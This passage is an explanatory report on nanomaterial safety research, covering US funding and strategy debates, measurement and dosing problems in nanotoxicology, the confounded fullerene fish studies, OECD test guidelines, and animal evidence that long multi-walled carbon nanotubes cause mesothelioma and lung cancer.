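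The amount of safety research therefore depended on each agency's purpose. In 2006, NIOSH devoted all of its nanotechnology research to risk and the EPA devoted 82 per cent, but their programmes were small, and together they reported only $7.5 million. The largest funder of safety research was NSF, which had no responsibility for public health or the environment. It devoted 6 per cent of a much larger budget, which came to $21 million, or 56 per cent of the reported federal total.

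This affected which questions were studied. The working group had drawn up 25 research priorities, five in each of five fields, and GAO matched the 97 confirmed projects against them. Forty-three projects were on human health, and 19 of those studied how nanomaterials interact with cells and tissues. Only five projects were about measuring exposure, all in workplaces. No project was mainly about how much nanomaterial the public took in from consumer products, and none set out to identify which groups of people were exposed or to follow their health. Of the 25 environmental projects, three addressed the field's top priority and 11 addressed its fourth.

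The agencies that would have to regulate these products were in a poor position to fill the gaps. Maynard told Congress that the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission had no listed budget for nanotechnology safety research, and that NIOSH and the EPA were badly overstretched. There was no central nanotechnology fund to help them. He wanted a coordinator with the authority to move money to where it was needed.

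In testimony to the same House committee, Richard Denison, a scientist at Environmental Defense (now EDF), went further. He argued that the NNI had a conflict of interest as well as too little power, because it was supposed to develop and promote nanotechnology while also searching hard for its risks (Denison, 2007). He thought the conflict showed in the small safety budget, the failure to separate research on risks from research on uses, and the slow progress towards a strategy. He added that the FDA and the EPA faced the same conflict, sometimes within a single office, and that a White House policy group had to approve agency proposals on nanotechnology's risks.

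His remedy was a "firewall" between the people promoting the technology and those examining its risks. Each side would have its own senior staff, with comparable authority, who reported directly to the leaders of their agency and the NNI. A body with a public health or environmental mission would direct all federal risk research.

GAO was sceptical of central direction. Research money was spread across the budgets of more than 20 agencies, and centralising it would be difficult and contrary to how the federal government had usually run science. Agency officials told the auditors that they preferred to set priorities from the bottom up, because each agency brought its own expertise. NIH, for example, had shaped the priorities on human health, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology those on measurement. GAO judged this coordination generally effective and listed the resulting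 joint grant programmes and shared staff. Much of its evidence came from the officials who ran the system, though the joint projects did exist.

Denison's argument about the NNI's lack of authority is better supported than the one about its conflict of interest. The lack of authority is a fact about how the NNI worked, and would have kept it from moving money even if everyone in it had been devoted to safety. The conflict of interest is an inference from results that the lack of authority could also explain. The later growth at NIH and the EPA complicates both arguments, because it shows that agencies could raise spending on risk under the same structure, without a central authority or a firewall. But under that structure no one could decide how much the work as a whole required, or make sure that someone took on the questions no agency had chosen.

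### Proposals for a fixed share

Several people tried to get round the problem by asking for a set amount. In April 2005 Denison proposed that the government spend at least $100 million a year on risk research. That June the president of Environmental Defense and the chief executive of DuPont, a chemical company that stood to sell nanomaterials, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that at least 10 per cent of federal nanotechnology research spending should go to risk research. A year later 14 companies and other organisations wrote to the congressional committees that control spending to ask for more money, but did not name a percentage. They argued that companies could test their own products only if public research first supplied the basic methods.

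Maynard wanted at least 10 per cent of the whole nanotechnology budget to go to EHS research. At least $50 million a year of that, a figure based on his own assessment of the most urgent needs, would pay for targeted research on specific questions that regulators and manufacturers needed answered soon. The rest would pay for more exploratory studies. A bill before the House in 2008, the National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act, included the 10 per cent minimum, a coordinator responsible for the risk strategy, and a public database of projects.

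Ten per cent of the NNI's 2006 budget would have been $130 million, more than three times what the NNI reported spending on safety research, but only about a ninth of the $1.18 billion that Choi and colleagues later estimated for testing every existing nanomaterial thoroughly. According to Denison, the NNI never publicly supported an increase. The 2008 bill did not become law, and the share reported in 2010 was about half of what the bill's supporters had wanted.

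A fixed share was open to reasonable objections. Ten per cent was a round number that nobody had derived from a list of necessary studies and their costs. Denison himself conceded that federal laboratories might not yet be able to use the money, and said that building their capacity should come first. A quota would also have given agencies a reason to stretch the definition of safety research. If NSF could report a water filter as safety research when it had no quota to meet, a legal minimum would have made this more tempting. Denison's proposal excluded research on applications for this reason, and Maynard wanted every project and its cost made public. A quota would have needed both rules to work.

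The argument for a minimum set by Congress is that each agency decided its own spending, so none was responsible for the total. A minimum would have given someone that responsibility. A fixed sum for named questions, like Maynard's $50 million, seems stronger than a share of the nanotechnology budget, because it is harder to meet by relabelling other research and does not shrink if the rest of the budget does.

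### A strategy without targets or costs

The other way to direct the research was to agree on a plan. In November 2005 the head of the NNI's coordination office told Congress that "a carefully designed research plan" should guide the work. The NNI published 75 research needs in September 2006, cut them to 25 priorities in August 2007, and issued its first strategy in February 2008. While the strategy was still pending, Denison quoted a *New York Times* journalist to criticize the slow pace.

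The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the 2008 strategy and concluded that it could be an effective tool. But according to GAO, the reviewers also found elements missing, including any measure of research progress. In 2012 a committee of the council published its own strategy. The committee called the NNI's planning documents "a considerable achievement" and credited the programme with getting regulators and research agencies to agree on what they needed to know. Yet it found that there was still no overall plan for government and industry that set priorities and made anyone accountable for delivering answers on time. Without one, people seemed to choose research mostly by what they assumed was important or found scientifically interesting. In 2006 the Royal Society had said much the same about British grants.

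By then the NNI had issued a second strategy, in October 2011. The National Research Council thought the strategy's principles for cooperation were useful but noted that they did not dictate which agency should do what. Of 98 people from universities, companies and other organisations who rated the strategy for GAO, 79 considered it somewhat or very effective at addressing the research needs. Some of them still complained that it lacked priorities, and one warned that relying on agencies to carry it out voluntarily might not be enough.

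GAO assessed the NNI's plans against six features it looks for in any national strategy and found two fully present. The plans explained their purpose and described the problem well, but they did not rank the research needs, set targets and dates for meeting them, or adequately estimate the cost. Individual agencies partly made up for this. Six of the seven that GAO reviewed had their own goals or measures, but only three reported the results to the public every year. Even if an agency showed that it had met its own target, Congress would not know how many of the research needs in the national plans remained unmet.

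GAO therefore recommended in May 2012 that the White House science office coordinate the development of performance measures, targets and time frames for the research and publish them. It also recommended that the office coordinate estimates of the money and other resources the research would need. Those estimates would have given the argument about percentages a factual basis, since a budget of $90 million can be judged only against the cost of the work. The science office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations.

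GAO now lists both recommendations as closed and not implemented. In June 2016 an NNI official told GAO that there were no public targets or dates beyond those in the 2011 strategic plan and a 2014 progress document. The official also said there was no estimate of the resources needed, only the yearly breakdown of each agency's spending.

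## Why did the science stay slow after funding rose?

Papers on the safety of nanomaterials multiplied as budgets grew. In *Nanosafety Research* (2014), Harald Krug of the Swiss materials laboratory Empa puts the total at about 5,000 by the end of 2010 and more than 10,000 three years later. He concludes that most of these papers gave no clear answer about safety, and that many contradicted themselves or reached wrong conclusions.

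Measurement problems caused much of the delay. Before toxicologists could say that a nanomaterial was harmful at a certain dose, they had to find out what was in the sample, spread the particles evenly through a liquid or the air, choose a unit for the dose, and rule out other causes of the effect. A mistake in an early step made the later ones unreliable, so a laboratory could spend its whole grant on an experiment that nobody could interpret.

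### Describing and preparing the sample

To describe a chemical that dissolves, a toxicologist mostly needs its formula and purity, but for a nanomaterial the laboratory also has to record the particles' size, shape, surface area, coating and tendency to clump.

Even size is hard to measure. One common instrument shines a laser through a liquid containing the particles and calculates their diameter from the light they scatter, usually by treating them as spheres. Small particles scatter light roughly in proportion to the sixth power of their diameter, so a clump 100 nanometres wide can scatter as much light as a million particles 10 nanometres wide. A few clumps can therefore hide the signal from the smaller particles. If the particles are not round, the result also depends on which dimension the laboratory reports. Rasmussen and colleagues show that the same powder can meet the definition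 of a nanomaterial by one measure of width but not by another.

Many laboratories used powders as supplied and repeated the supplier's figures, which were sometimes wrong. According to Krug, few groups checked for contamination. The usual contaminants are endotoxins, fragments of bacteria that cause inflammation. They make cells release the same inflammatory signals as irritating particles do, so some researchers published false positives.

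DaNa, a project that publishes safety information on nanomaterials for the public, screened papers against a checklist before relying on them. Depending on the material and the subject, it rejected up to 90 per cent because they lacked information, such as a proper description of the particles. Krug also cites a 2012 review by Hristozov and colleagues, in which only 32 per cent of 302 papers on titanium dioxide and 13 per cent of 279 on zinc oxide met the review's own criteria. Krug acknowledges that these shares depend on how strict the criteria are. A rejected paper may still be correct, but its readers cannot tell which particles its results apply to.

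The particles also have to stay apart during the test. Many nanomaterials barely dissolve, and in a liquid they tend to clump and sink. How quickly this happens depends on their surface charge, the liquid's acidity and salt content, any other matter floating in it, and how the laboratory mixed the sample. Two teams can therefore start with the same weight of the same powder and expose their cells to different clump sizes and doses.

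When nanoparticles clump and sink in tests on algae, the real dose can be much lower than the stated one, according to *Toxicity of Engineered Nanomaterials to Microalgae*. Particles that stay suspended may also block light, so the algae photosynthesise less even without being poisoned.

In a dish of human or animal cells, the error is usually in the opposite direction, because the cells lie on the bottom and the particles settle on top of them. Krug describes an experiment in which the particles formed a layer 500 nanometres thick. Cells under such a layer may die from a lack of nutrients and oxygen. A concentration that does not look extreme can produce such a layer. If the particles have a density of 4 grams per cubic centimetre and fill half the layer's volume, the layer contains about 0.1 milligrams per square centimetre. In a dish filled to a depth of 3 millimetres, that is about 0.3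 milligrams per millilitre of liquid.

Tests on the lungs of animals had a similar problem. The realistic method is inhalation, in which animals breathe a controlled mist or dust, normally for four to six hours a day over several days or weeks. Many groups could not afford the equipment, so they used instillation, which puts a liquid containing the particles directly into the airways. Instillation is simpler, but it delivers a high dose to one place at once, and some animals suffocated because the liquid blocked their airways. Krug found considerably more instillation than inhalation studies among the papers published since 2000, although toxicologists had described the limits of instillation by that year.

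### Choosing a unit for the dose

Regulators rank chemicals by mass, for example in micrograms per millilitre, and using the same unit for nanomaterials makes them easy to compare with other substances. But toxicologists had already warned in the 1990s that mass would be a misleading measure wherever the number of particles or their surface area caused the harm.

Suppose a dust inflames the lung in proportion to its surface area, and a laboratory compares particles 20 and 200 nanometres wide with the same chemistry. A milligram of the smaller particles has ten times the surface area and a thousand times as many particles. The table shows how the laboratory's reported result would depend on the unit it chose.

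| Unit of dose | Toxicity of the 20 nm particles relative to the 200 nm particles |
|---|---|
| Mass | 10 times as toxic |
| Surface area | Equally toxic |
| Number of particles | One hundredth as toxic |

All three results correctly describe the same experiment. A regulator who saw only the first might conclude that small size creates a new danger, while the second suggests that the smaller dust acts like the larger one and simply has more surface per gram. Rasmussen and colleagues report that the question of the best unit had still not been settled in 2025. Results in one unit are easy to convert into another if the researchers recorded the particles' size, shape and degree of clumping. Many did not, so their results cannot be reinterpreted when opinion about the best unit changes.

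Harm also depends on the dose inside the body, and the dose that reaches an organ may differ greatly from the dose a researcher puts into the food or air. To measure the internal dose, a laboratory has to extract a tiny amount of particles from tissue without altering them. Chemical analysis alone may not be enough. Silver particles, for example, dissolve slowly in the body, so finding silver in a liver does not show whether particles reached it or only dissolved metal did.

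Some researchers also used doses that nobody would encounter. Krug examined 16 papers that described nanomaterials passing through the gut and affecting the rest of the body. More than half used doses of 1 to 5 grams per kilogram of body weight, equivalent to a 70-kilogram adult swallowing 70 to 350 grams. Such experiments may help explain how particles move or injure tissue, but a regulator cannot use them to determine whether a food containing a few milligrams is safe.

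### The fullerene studies in fish

The best-known early warning about nanomaterials in water concerned fullerenes, or "buckyballs", hollow cages of 60 carbon atoms. In April 2004 Eva Oberdörster, an environmental toxicologist at Southern Methodist University in Texas, reported damage in the brains of young largemouth bass exposed to them. Semiconductor Digest's *Environmental journal publishes controversial buckyball study* (2004) describes considerable debate about the study inside and outside the industry in the week before publication.

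Oberdörster kept nine fish, three to a tank, for 48 hours in water containing half a part per million of fullerenes, and nine others in clean water. She then measured lipid peroxidation, which is chemical damage to the fats in cell membranes caused by reactive oxygen. Compared with the controls, the exposed fish had 17 times as much of it in their brains but tended to have less in their gills and liver. Four smaller fish kept at double the concentration showed no clear further increase in the brain, although a simple relation between dose and effect would predict one. Semiconductor Digest reported "rates of brain damage" 17 times higher, but the figure refers to the level of a chemical marker, not the number of fish with injured brains.

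The study's weak point was how the fullerenes got into the water. Fullerenes hardly dissolve in water, so the laboratory that supplied them first dissolved them in tetrahydrofuran (THF), an organic solvent, then added water and evaporated the solvent. This might have left solvent residues in the exposed fish's water, while the control fish lived in water that had never contained THF. Oberdörster was careful about other sources of error. For example, she checked whether fullerenes absorbed enough light to disturb the lipid test, and found that the effect was tiny. But without a tank of solvent-treated water containing no fullerenes, nobody could tell whether the fullerenes or the residues had harmed the fish.

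Henry, Menn and colleagues made that comparison in zebrafish larvae in *Attributing Effects of Aqueous C60 Nano-Aggregates to Tetrahydrofuran Decomposition Products* (2007). They prepared one batch of water with fullerenes and THF, another with THF alone, and a third by stirring fullerenes into water for a week without solvent. After the larvae had spent 72 hours in the water, the team counted the deaths and measured how many genes in the survivors had become more or less active than in larvae kept in clean water.

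| Water | Survival | Genes with changed activity |
|---|---|---|
| Fullerenes stirred into water | No significant difference from clean water | 10 |
| THF, no fullerenes | Half died when treated water made up 6.3% of the tank | 217 |
| THF and fullerenes | Half died when treated water made up 3.1% of the tank | 271 |

The two THF treatments changed the activity of 182 genes in common, always in the same direction. Genes that protect cells against oxidative damage became three to seven times as active in both. Larvae never exposed to fullerenes therefore showed a response that a researcher might have blamed on fullerenes.

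Henry and colleagues found no THF in the purified water, but they did find substances that form when THF breaks down. One of these, gamma-butyrolactone, killed half the larvae at 47 milligrams per litre in a separate test. The researchers suggest that this compound may explain the toxicity that others had attributed to fullerenes.

Henry and colleagues' own figures suggest that gamma-butyrolactone was only part of the explanation. At the dilutions that killed half the larvae, the water contained only about 10 milligrams of it per litre without fullerenes and about 5 with them, well below the 47 that killed half when it was tested alone. Other breakdown products probably contributed. Krug, citing work by his own group, blames peroxides that form as THF ages. The mixture with fullerenes was about twice as toxic as the solvent-treated water alone. Henry and colleagues could not tell whether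 the fullerenes were harmful themselves, helped more breakdown products to form, or interacted with those products.

Henry and colleagues did not retest the water from the bass experiment either. Oberdörster's supplier had removed the solvent by a different procedure, and she had used a different species and measured damage to fats in the brain rather than gene activity. The result from Henry and colleagues shows that the 2004 experiment could not establish that fullerenes caused the damage, but it leaves open whether fullerenes are harmful. *Intraperitoneal Exposure to Nano/Microparticles of Fullerene (C60) Increases Acetylcholinesterase Activity* later reported that zebrafish injected with fullerenes showed no effect after 6 or 12 hours, but that those given the highest dose had more damage to fats in the brain after 24 hours. Injection bypasses the gills and gut, so this is weak evidence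 about fish swimming in contaminated water.

The missing control would have required a few more tanks in 2004. Without it, almost three years passed before Henry and colleagues published the comparison. In 2021, *An Update Report on the Biosafety and Potential Toxicity of Fullerene-Based Nanomaterials* still described the original result alongside other studies of toxicity in fish.

### When particles disturb the test

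Nanomaterials can also produce false results by interfering with the test. Many tests on cells use a dye whose colour or glow shows how many cells are alive or how stressed they are. Particles may absorb the light that the instrument measures, or bind the dye to their large surfaces and remove it from the liquid. Depending on the test, this can make healthy cells look dead or injured cells look healthy.

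Ong, MacCormack and colleagues (2014), in *Widespread Nanoparticle-Assay Interference*, suggest that nanoparticles' interference with toxicity tests may help explain why laboratories reported different degrees of toxicity for the same particles. *Experimental and Computational Nanotoxicology* describes a study of 24 nanomaterials in four standard tests, in which Kroll and colleagues found that the interference varied with the particle, its concentration and the test. Checking that many materials for interference means examining 96 combinations of material and test, each at several concentrations, before researchers can begin to measure toxicity.

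A systematic review, *Nanoparticle-induced interference with common in vitro assays*, found that every class of nanomaterial it covered disturbed at least one standard test at commonly used concentrations. A particle's chemical and physical properties did not reliably predict the strength or direction of the interference, so researchers seem to need to check each new combination of material and test. According to the review, a large majority of papers published before 2014 left out these checks.

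### Measuring exposure and comparing laboratories

Measuring exposure is difficult too. Simpler optical counters miss particles smaller than about 300 nanometres. Condensation particle counters can count nanoparticles in workplace air, but they cannot identify them. In a factory, some may come from the product and others from a vehicle outside or a heater in the room.

Soil and water are harder still, because they are full of natural particles and only a small fraction of the total is manufactured. Detection methods have improved a great deal since the 2000s, but Rasmussen and colleagues report that these methods usually cannot distinguish manufactured particles from natural ones. Researchers have therefore built models that use production volumes to estimate how much material escapes from products and how much of it ends up in a river or field. These models help predict where particles are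 likely to go, but the production figures have large gaps, and nobody has the field measurements needed to check the predicted concentrations fully.

To compare results, laboratories needed standard samples, called reference materials. If one team finds that a titanium dioxide powder is toxic and another does not, the difference may lie in the cells, the method or the powder. Reference materials rule out the powder because they are uniform and stable enough for laboratories in different places to test what is effectively the same material. Some also come with certified values for properties such as particle size.

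The European Commission's Joint Research Centre opened a repository of nanomaterials in 2009, initially to supply the OECD's testing programme. It divided single batches into small samples and sent them to laboratories. Most samples were "representative test materials", which are uniform and stable but do not have a certified value for the property under study. Researchers used them in many later projects, and they became some of the best-described nanomaterials available. Institutes in Germany and the United States also supplied reference materials. Even so, Rasmussen and colleagues listed the limited supply of such materials as an unsolved problem in 2025.

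### From a working party to test guidelines

A test guideline is a method that the OECD's member countries have agreed on. If a laboratory follows it and meets the OECD's rules on good practice, regulators in all participating countries accept the data, so a company does not have to repeat the test for each market. Agreement takes a long time because researchers first have to show that a method is reliable and relevant, and the countries then have to reach consensus.

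Most existing guidelines were written for chemicals that dissolve. For example, one standard test measures how a substance divides between water and an oily liquid called octanol, and regulators use the ratio to predict whether the substance will build up in living things. Insoluble particles don't divide between the liquids this way, so the ratio is meaningless for them. A common test for mutations in bacteria was also unsuitable for nanomaterials.

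The OECD set up its Working Party on Manufactured Nanomaterials in 2006. Its members tested 11 types of nanomaterial, partly to learn which existing methods would work. The main guidelines came much later.

| Year | OECD step |
|---|---|
| 2006 | Working party established |
| 2012 | Guidance on preparing samples and measuring doses |
| 2017 | Guideline on how well particles stay dispersed in simulated natural waters |
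| 2018 | Inhalation guidelines for 28-day and 90-day studies, adapted to nanomaterials |
| 2022 | Guideline on surface area per unit of volume |
| 2023 | Guidelines on particle size, on how strongly particles repel water, and on a cell test for immune effects |
| 2025 | Methods still in preparation for dustiness, dissolution, surface coatings, movement through the body and genetic damage |

The guideline on particle size appeared in 2023, 17 years after the working party began, although size is what defines a nanomaterial. Until then, there was no agreed procedure that made one laboratory's measurement acceptable everywhere. Laboratories could still measure particles, and regulators could accept other evidence if they judged it sound.

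Scientific difficulty explains only part of this delay. Someone also had to turn published research into procedures that ordinary laboratories could repeat. European governments eventually organised some of that work through the Malta Initiative, a voluntary network, and the European Union funded projects such as NanoHarmony, which developed guidelines from existing knowledge and data. If existing knowledge was enough for some of these guidelines, earlier funding could probably have produced them sooner.

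### The five grand challenges

In November 2006 Andrew Maynard and 13 other scientists set out five "grand challenges" in *Nature*, with deadlines over the next 15 years. They wanted instruments to measure exposure, methods to test toxicity, models to predict harm, ways to assess a product over its whole life, and research programmes to coordinate the work. Meeting the deadlines depended on money and cooperation that the scientists could not guarantee.

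Some of the targets addressed the measurement problems. The group did not know whether the number, surface area or mass of airborne particles would matter most, so it proposed a cheap personal sampler that would record all three at once. Researchers could then have reinterpreted the records once they knew more.

The table compares the main targets with the outcomes. Except for the first row, the outcomes come from the 2025 review by Rasmussen and colleagues.

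| Target | Due | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic research programmes | 2007 | The first US strategy came in 2008, without targets or costs |
| International agreement on a set of cell tests | 2008 | In 2025 laboratories still lacked common rules on cell models, sample preparation and dose |
| Cheap personal air sampler for number, surface area and mass | 2009 | Instruments improved, but measuring nanomaterials in air remained a listed gap in 2025 |
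| Validation of the cell tests | 2011 | Few had completed OECD validation by 2025 |
| Investigation of fibre-shaped particles | 2011 | Only four long inhalation studies, on three carbon nanotubes, met OECD standards by 2025 |
| Instruments to track particles in water | 2011 | Detection improved, but usually could not separate manufactured from natural particles |
| Assessment over a product's whole life | 2011 | Models could estimate releases, but production data had large gaps |
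| Models predicting behaviour and harm | 2016 | Environmental models existed without full validation, and a model of lung scarring was still qualitative |
| Validated alternatives to animal tests | 2021 | Only a few OECD guidelines were available by 2025 |

Researchers did not fully meet any of the technical targets on time, but they made useful progress on most of them. They did better on the fibre question than the number of studies suggests, because they identified one type of nanotube as a serious concern. Two of the four inhalation studies appeared before the 2011 deadline.

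Maynard and Robert Aitken, another of the original group, reviewed the challenges in 2016. According to the Institute of Occupational Medicine's summary of their article, *‘Safe handling of nanotechnology’ ten years on* (2016), they saw substantial progress in some areas and critical shortfalls in others. They also argued that the remaining problems applied to new materials in general, and that the goals were "as relevant today" as they had been ten years earlier. This was their personal assessment of goals they had helped to write, and Aitken was chief executive of the institute that published the summary. But the OECD's unfinished list of methods supports their view that much remained to be done.

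Some deadlines were also unrealistic from the start. The group considered standard samples essential for agreeing on cell tests, but the tests were due in 2008 and the Joint Research Centre's repository did not open until 2009. Laboratories then had to validate the tests by repeating them and comparing results. More money could have shortened each stage, but the stages could not all have happened at the same time.

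### Why so many papers were of little use

Technical difficulty does not explain everything that Krug criticises, since researchers can include a control group, check a supplier's figures or choose a plausible dose without a new instrument. Krug points out that in 1973 the toxicologist Dietrich Henschler was already calling for standard methods, minimum requirements and quality control in toxicology laboratories. Krug also complains that many teams publishing nanosafety papers included no toxicologist, and that laboratories in Europe routinely duplicated one another's work.

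Krug also describes most of the papers as studies of mechanism, meaning how a particle might affect a cell. High doses can be reasonable in such studies because they make the effect easier to see. A safety assessment, however, has to establish the doses at which harm begins and at which it no longer appears. Confusion arose when authors presented a mechanism seen at a very high dose as evidence of danger in ordinary use.

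Krug's review has limits. Applying DaNa's full checklist to thousands of papers would have taken years, so he used a coarser filter, which excluded, for example, papers with no information on particle size. He also counted a study as good quality if it either met the DaNa criteria or appeared in a journal with an impact factor above 6. Impact factor measures how often other papers cite a journal, which is a poor test of whether an experiment had the right controls. But his broader criticism does not depend on the good-quality label, and the separate reviews of titanium dioxide, zinc oxide and test interference support it.

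Academic incentives help to explain why these problems persisted. Rasmussen and colleagues observe that researchers mostly work at the forefront of their specialities and do not generate routine data. A regulator may need a tenth variety of carbon nanotube tested by an established method, but that work is unlikely to earn a scientist a prominent publication. Scientists have more reason to develop a new cell model or propose a new mechanism, even if no other laboratory uses the same method. Public funders could have paid for routine tests separately, or required grant applicants to describe their particles and include controls.

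Poor records reduced the value of even sound experiments. A 2020 study of eNanoMapper, a large European database, found that entries on the physical and chemical properties of nanomaterials often lacked details such as how the laboratory had prepared the sample or how uncertain the measurement was. Without these details, other researchers could not reliably combine the results or use them to predict how similar materials would behave.

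Companies were better placed to run routine tests on the materials they sold, but the law did not always require them to, and many could not afford it. They also kept the exact properties of their materials confidential, so outside toxicologists often could not tell whether a published study of one nanotube applied to a particular company's product. Rasmussen and colleagues suggest "trusted environments", formal agreements that would let companies share sensitive data with the authorities without releasing it to competitors.

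## What did the research find about harm?

The clearest evidence of harm concerns one type of carbon nanotube. In 1998 *Science* ran a headline asking whether nanotubes were "the next asbestos". Ten years later, toxicologists first published experiments in which nanotubes gave animals mesothelioma, the cancer most closely associated with asbestos. Eight years after that, a study first found cancer in animals that had simply breathed nanotubes for most of their lives. Companies were selling nanotubes for much of that time. Studies of the other common nanomaterials found milder effects, or effects that depended heavily on how the material entered the body.

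### Why long, thin fibres injure the lining of the lung

Many dusts can scar the lung. Asbestos also damages the pleura, the thin membranes that cover the lungs and line the chest wall, where mesothelioma usually starts. Donaldson, Murphy and colleagues (2010), in *Asbestos, carbon nanotubes and the pleural mesothelium*, explain that a fibre is dangerous if it is long, thin and durable. Its chemistry matters mainly because it determines how long the fibre lasts in the body. This rule holds for asbestos minerals, glass, ceramics and an organic fibre.

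A thin fibre lines up with the air flowing through the lung, so it travels like a compact particle only about three times as wide as the fibre. Fibres more than 50 micrometres long can therefore reach the deepest airways, where there are no beating hairs to sweep them out. There, the lung relies on macrophages, cells that swallow foreign matter and carry it away. In rats, macrophages clear half of a dose of compact particles or short fibres in about 60 days. But they cannot easily enclose a fibre longer than about 20 micrometres. The cell stretches along the fibre, fails to close around it, and triggers inflammation, a process toxicologists call frustrated phagocytosis. Durable fibres build up in the lung, while fibres that slowly dissolve tend to weaken and break into pieces that macrophages can remove.

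In 2010, Donaldson and colleagues proposed a hypothesis to explain the damage to the pleura. A small fraction of the particles that settle in the lung passes into the fluid between the pleura's two membranes, which drains through pores in the outer one. Short fibres drain out with the fluid, but long ones get stuck at the pores. Macrophages gather there and fail to swallow them, and the inflammation continues beside cells that can turn cancerous. Nobody knew at the time how particles reached the fluid.

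The evidence that fibre length itself matters is firmer. In an older experiment that Donaldson and colleagues describe, rats breathed in equal weights of the same asbestos, either as long fibres or milled into short ones. The long fibres caused many tumours and much scarring, while the short ones caused almost none.

Some carbon nanotubes are long, straight and stiff, while others are short, or long but tangled into balls that a macrophage can swallow whole. If the fibre rule applies to nanotubes, only the long, stiff ones should behave like asbestos.

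### The mouse experiments of 2008

Two groups tested this prediction in 2008 by injecting nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. The abdomen has the same kind of lining as the chest, and injecting nanotubes is far simpler than having mice inhale them for months under controlled conditions.

Craig Poland, Donaldson and their colleagues in Edinburgh gave ordinary mice 50 micrograms each of nanotubes or asbestos. *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, a review of the early studies, reports that after a week the long nanotubes had caused inflammation and granulomas, which are knots of immune cells around foreign material, while the short ones had not. The response to long nanotubes was at least as strong as that to long asbestos. Short asbestos and tangled nanotubes caused no significant inflammation. The experiment was much too short to show whether the inflammation would lead to cancer.

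The other group, at Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences, did look for cancer. *Induction of mesothelioma in p53+/− mouse by intraperitoneal application* (Takagi, Hirose and colleagues, 2008) tested MWCNT-7, a multi-walled nanotube (several tubes nested inside one another) made by the Japanese company Mitsui. The mice had only one working copy of p53, a gene that suppresses tumours, and were known to be sensitive to asbestos. Each mouse received a single injection of nanotubes, blue asbestos or fullerenes, with 19 mice in each group. Annette Santamaria, a consultant toxicologist who reviewed the study, puts the incidence of mesothelioma after the first case appeared at 14 of 16 mice given nanotubes and 14 of 18 given asbestos. None of the mice given fullerenes developed tumours.

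Critics objected to the dose, the mice and the route. Each mouse had received 3 milligrams, 60 times the Edinburgh dose. For a 25-gram mouse, that is equivalent to injecting more than 8 grams into a 70-kilogram adult. Santamaria pointed out that the mice were prone to tumours and that people would inhale nanotubes, not have them injected into the abdomen. Takagi and colleagues had called only for companies to control exposure to such fibres until a full assessment was complete.

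Four years later, the group answered the objection about dose in *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes* (Takagi, Hirose and colleagues, 2012). They gave the same strain of mice much smaller amounts of nanotubes and watched them for a year.

| Dose per mouse | Approximate number of fibres | Mice with mesothelioma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 of 20 |
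| 3 micrograms | 1 million | 5 of 20 |
| 30 micrograms | 10 million | 17 of 20 |
| 300 micrograms | 100 million | 19 of 20 |

The 15 tumour-free mice in the lowest-dose group all had abnormal patches of lining that the researchers regard as a possible first step towards mesothelioma. A larger dose produced more tumours but did not make the first ones appear sooner. The researchers argue that this fits frustrated phagocytosis, because each stuck fibre would inflame the cells next to it and a larger dose would create more sites of inflammation. They also suggest there may be no practical safe threshold, but their data cannot settle that because 3 micrograms was the smallest dose they tested.

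In *Induction of mesothelioma by a single intrascrotal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotube*, Sakamoto, Nakae and colleagues (2009) produced mesothelioma in rats with no genetic modification, though only seven animals received nanotubes. Length mattered again in a two-year study. According to *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*, none of the rats given 2 to 20 milligrams of nanotubes shorter than a micrometre developed mesothelioma.

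Other multi-walled nanotubes besides MWCNT-7 also caused cancer after injection. In *The carcinogenic effect of various multi-walled carbon nanotubes (MWCNTs) after intraperitoneal injection*, Rittinghausen, Hackbarth and colleagues (2014) injected four types of multi-walled nanotube in a study of 500 rats. They matched the doses by the number of fibres that met the World Health Organization's size criteria for long, thin fibres, rather than by weight. All four types caused mesotheliomas, according to TURI's *Comparison of endpoints of concern for current HHS to Carbon Nanotubes*, a digest from a Massachusetts institute that works to reduce the use of toxic chemicals. The experiments left little doubt that enough long nanotubes could cause mesothelioma if they reached the lining, but could not establish how many would reach it from factory air.

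### A workplace limit, a cancer classification and a two-year study

The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) had to advise factories before anyone had finished a long inhalation study. Its *Occupational Exposure to Carbon Nanotubes and Nanofibers* (2013) reviewed 54 animal studies, of which 44 found lung inflammation, 27 found granulomas and 25 found scarring. NIOSH recommended limiting workers' exposure to 1 microgram of nanotubes or nanofibres per cubic metre of air, averaged over an eight-hour shift.

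That limit was the smallest amount that laboratories could measure reliably, and NIOSH did not present it as safe. It estimated that 0.5 to 16 per cent of workers exposed at the limit for a 45-year career might develop slight or mild changes in the lung. These are upper estimates, extrapolated from rats and mice. In a 2010 draft, NIOSH had thought that concentrations below 1 microgram might be harmful, but instruments at the time could not measure less than 7, which limited how much protection workers were offered.

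The United States had no legal limit for nanotubes, and NIOSH warned that employers might apply the limit for graphite, another form of carbon. That limit, 5,000 micrograms per cubic metre, would have been far too weak.

In October 2014, 21 cancer experts from ten countries met to consider the question at the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) in Lyon (The Lancet Oncology, 2014). They had the injection studies and a new experiment by Sargent and colleagues, which *A Review of the Carcinogenic Potential of Thick Rigid and Thin Flexible Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes* (2025) calls essential to their decision. In that experiment, some mice received a chemical that starts tumours, and some breathed MWCNT-7 for three weeks.

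| Treatment | Mice with lung tumours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clean air | 13 of 56 | 23% |
| MWCNT-7 only | 13 of 49 | 27% |
| Tumour-starting chemical only | 28 of 54 | 52% |
| Chemical, then MWCNT-7 | 38 of 42 | 90% |

Three weeks of exposure to nanotubes alone made little difference to the number of mice with tumours, but exposure after the chemical greatly increased it. IARC (2017) classified MWCNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans". It listed all other multi-walled nanotubes and all single-walled ones as "not classifiable" because the evidence from animals was inadequate, which does not mean they are safe. The study by Rittinghausen and colleagues, which might have been relevant to some of these other types, appeared the month after IARC's meeting.

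The long inhalation study, *Lung carcinogenicity of inhaled multi-walled carbon nanotube in rats* (Kasai, Umeda and colleagues, 2016), came out two years later. The researchers had to build a machine that could keep MWCNT-7 floating as single fibres. They put 400 rats in chambers for six hours a day, five days a week, for two years, and tested each concentration on 50 males and 50 females.

| Micrograms per cubic metre | Males with lung cancer | Females with lung cancer | Rats of either sex with scarred air sacs |
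|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 0 of 100 |
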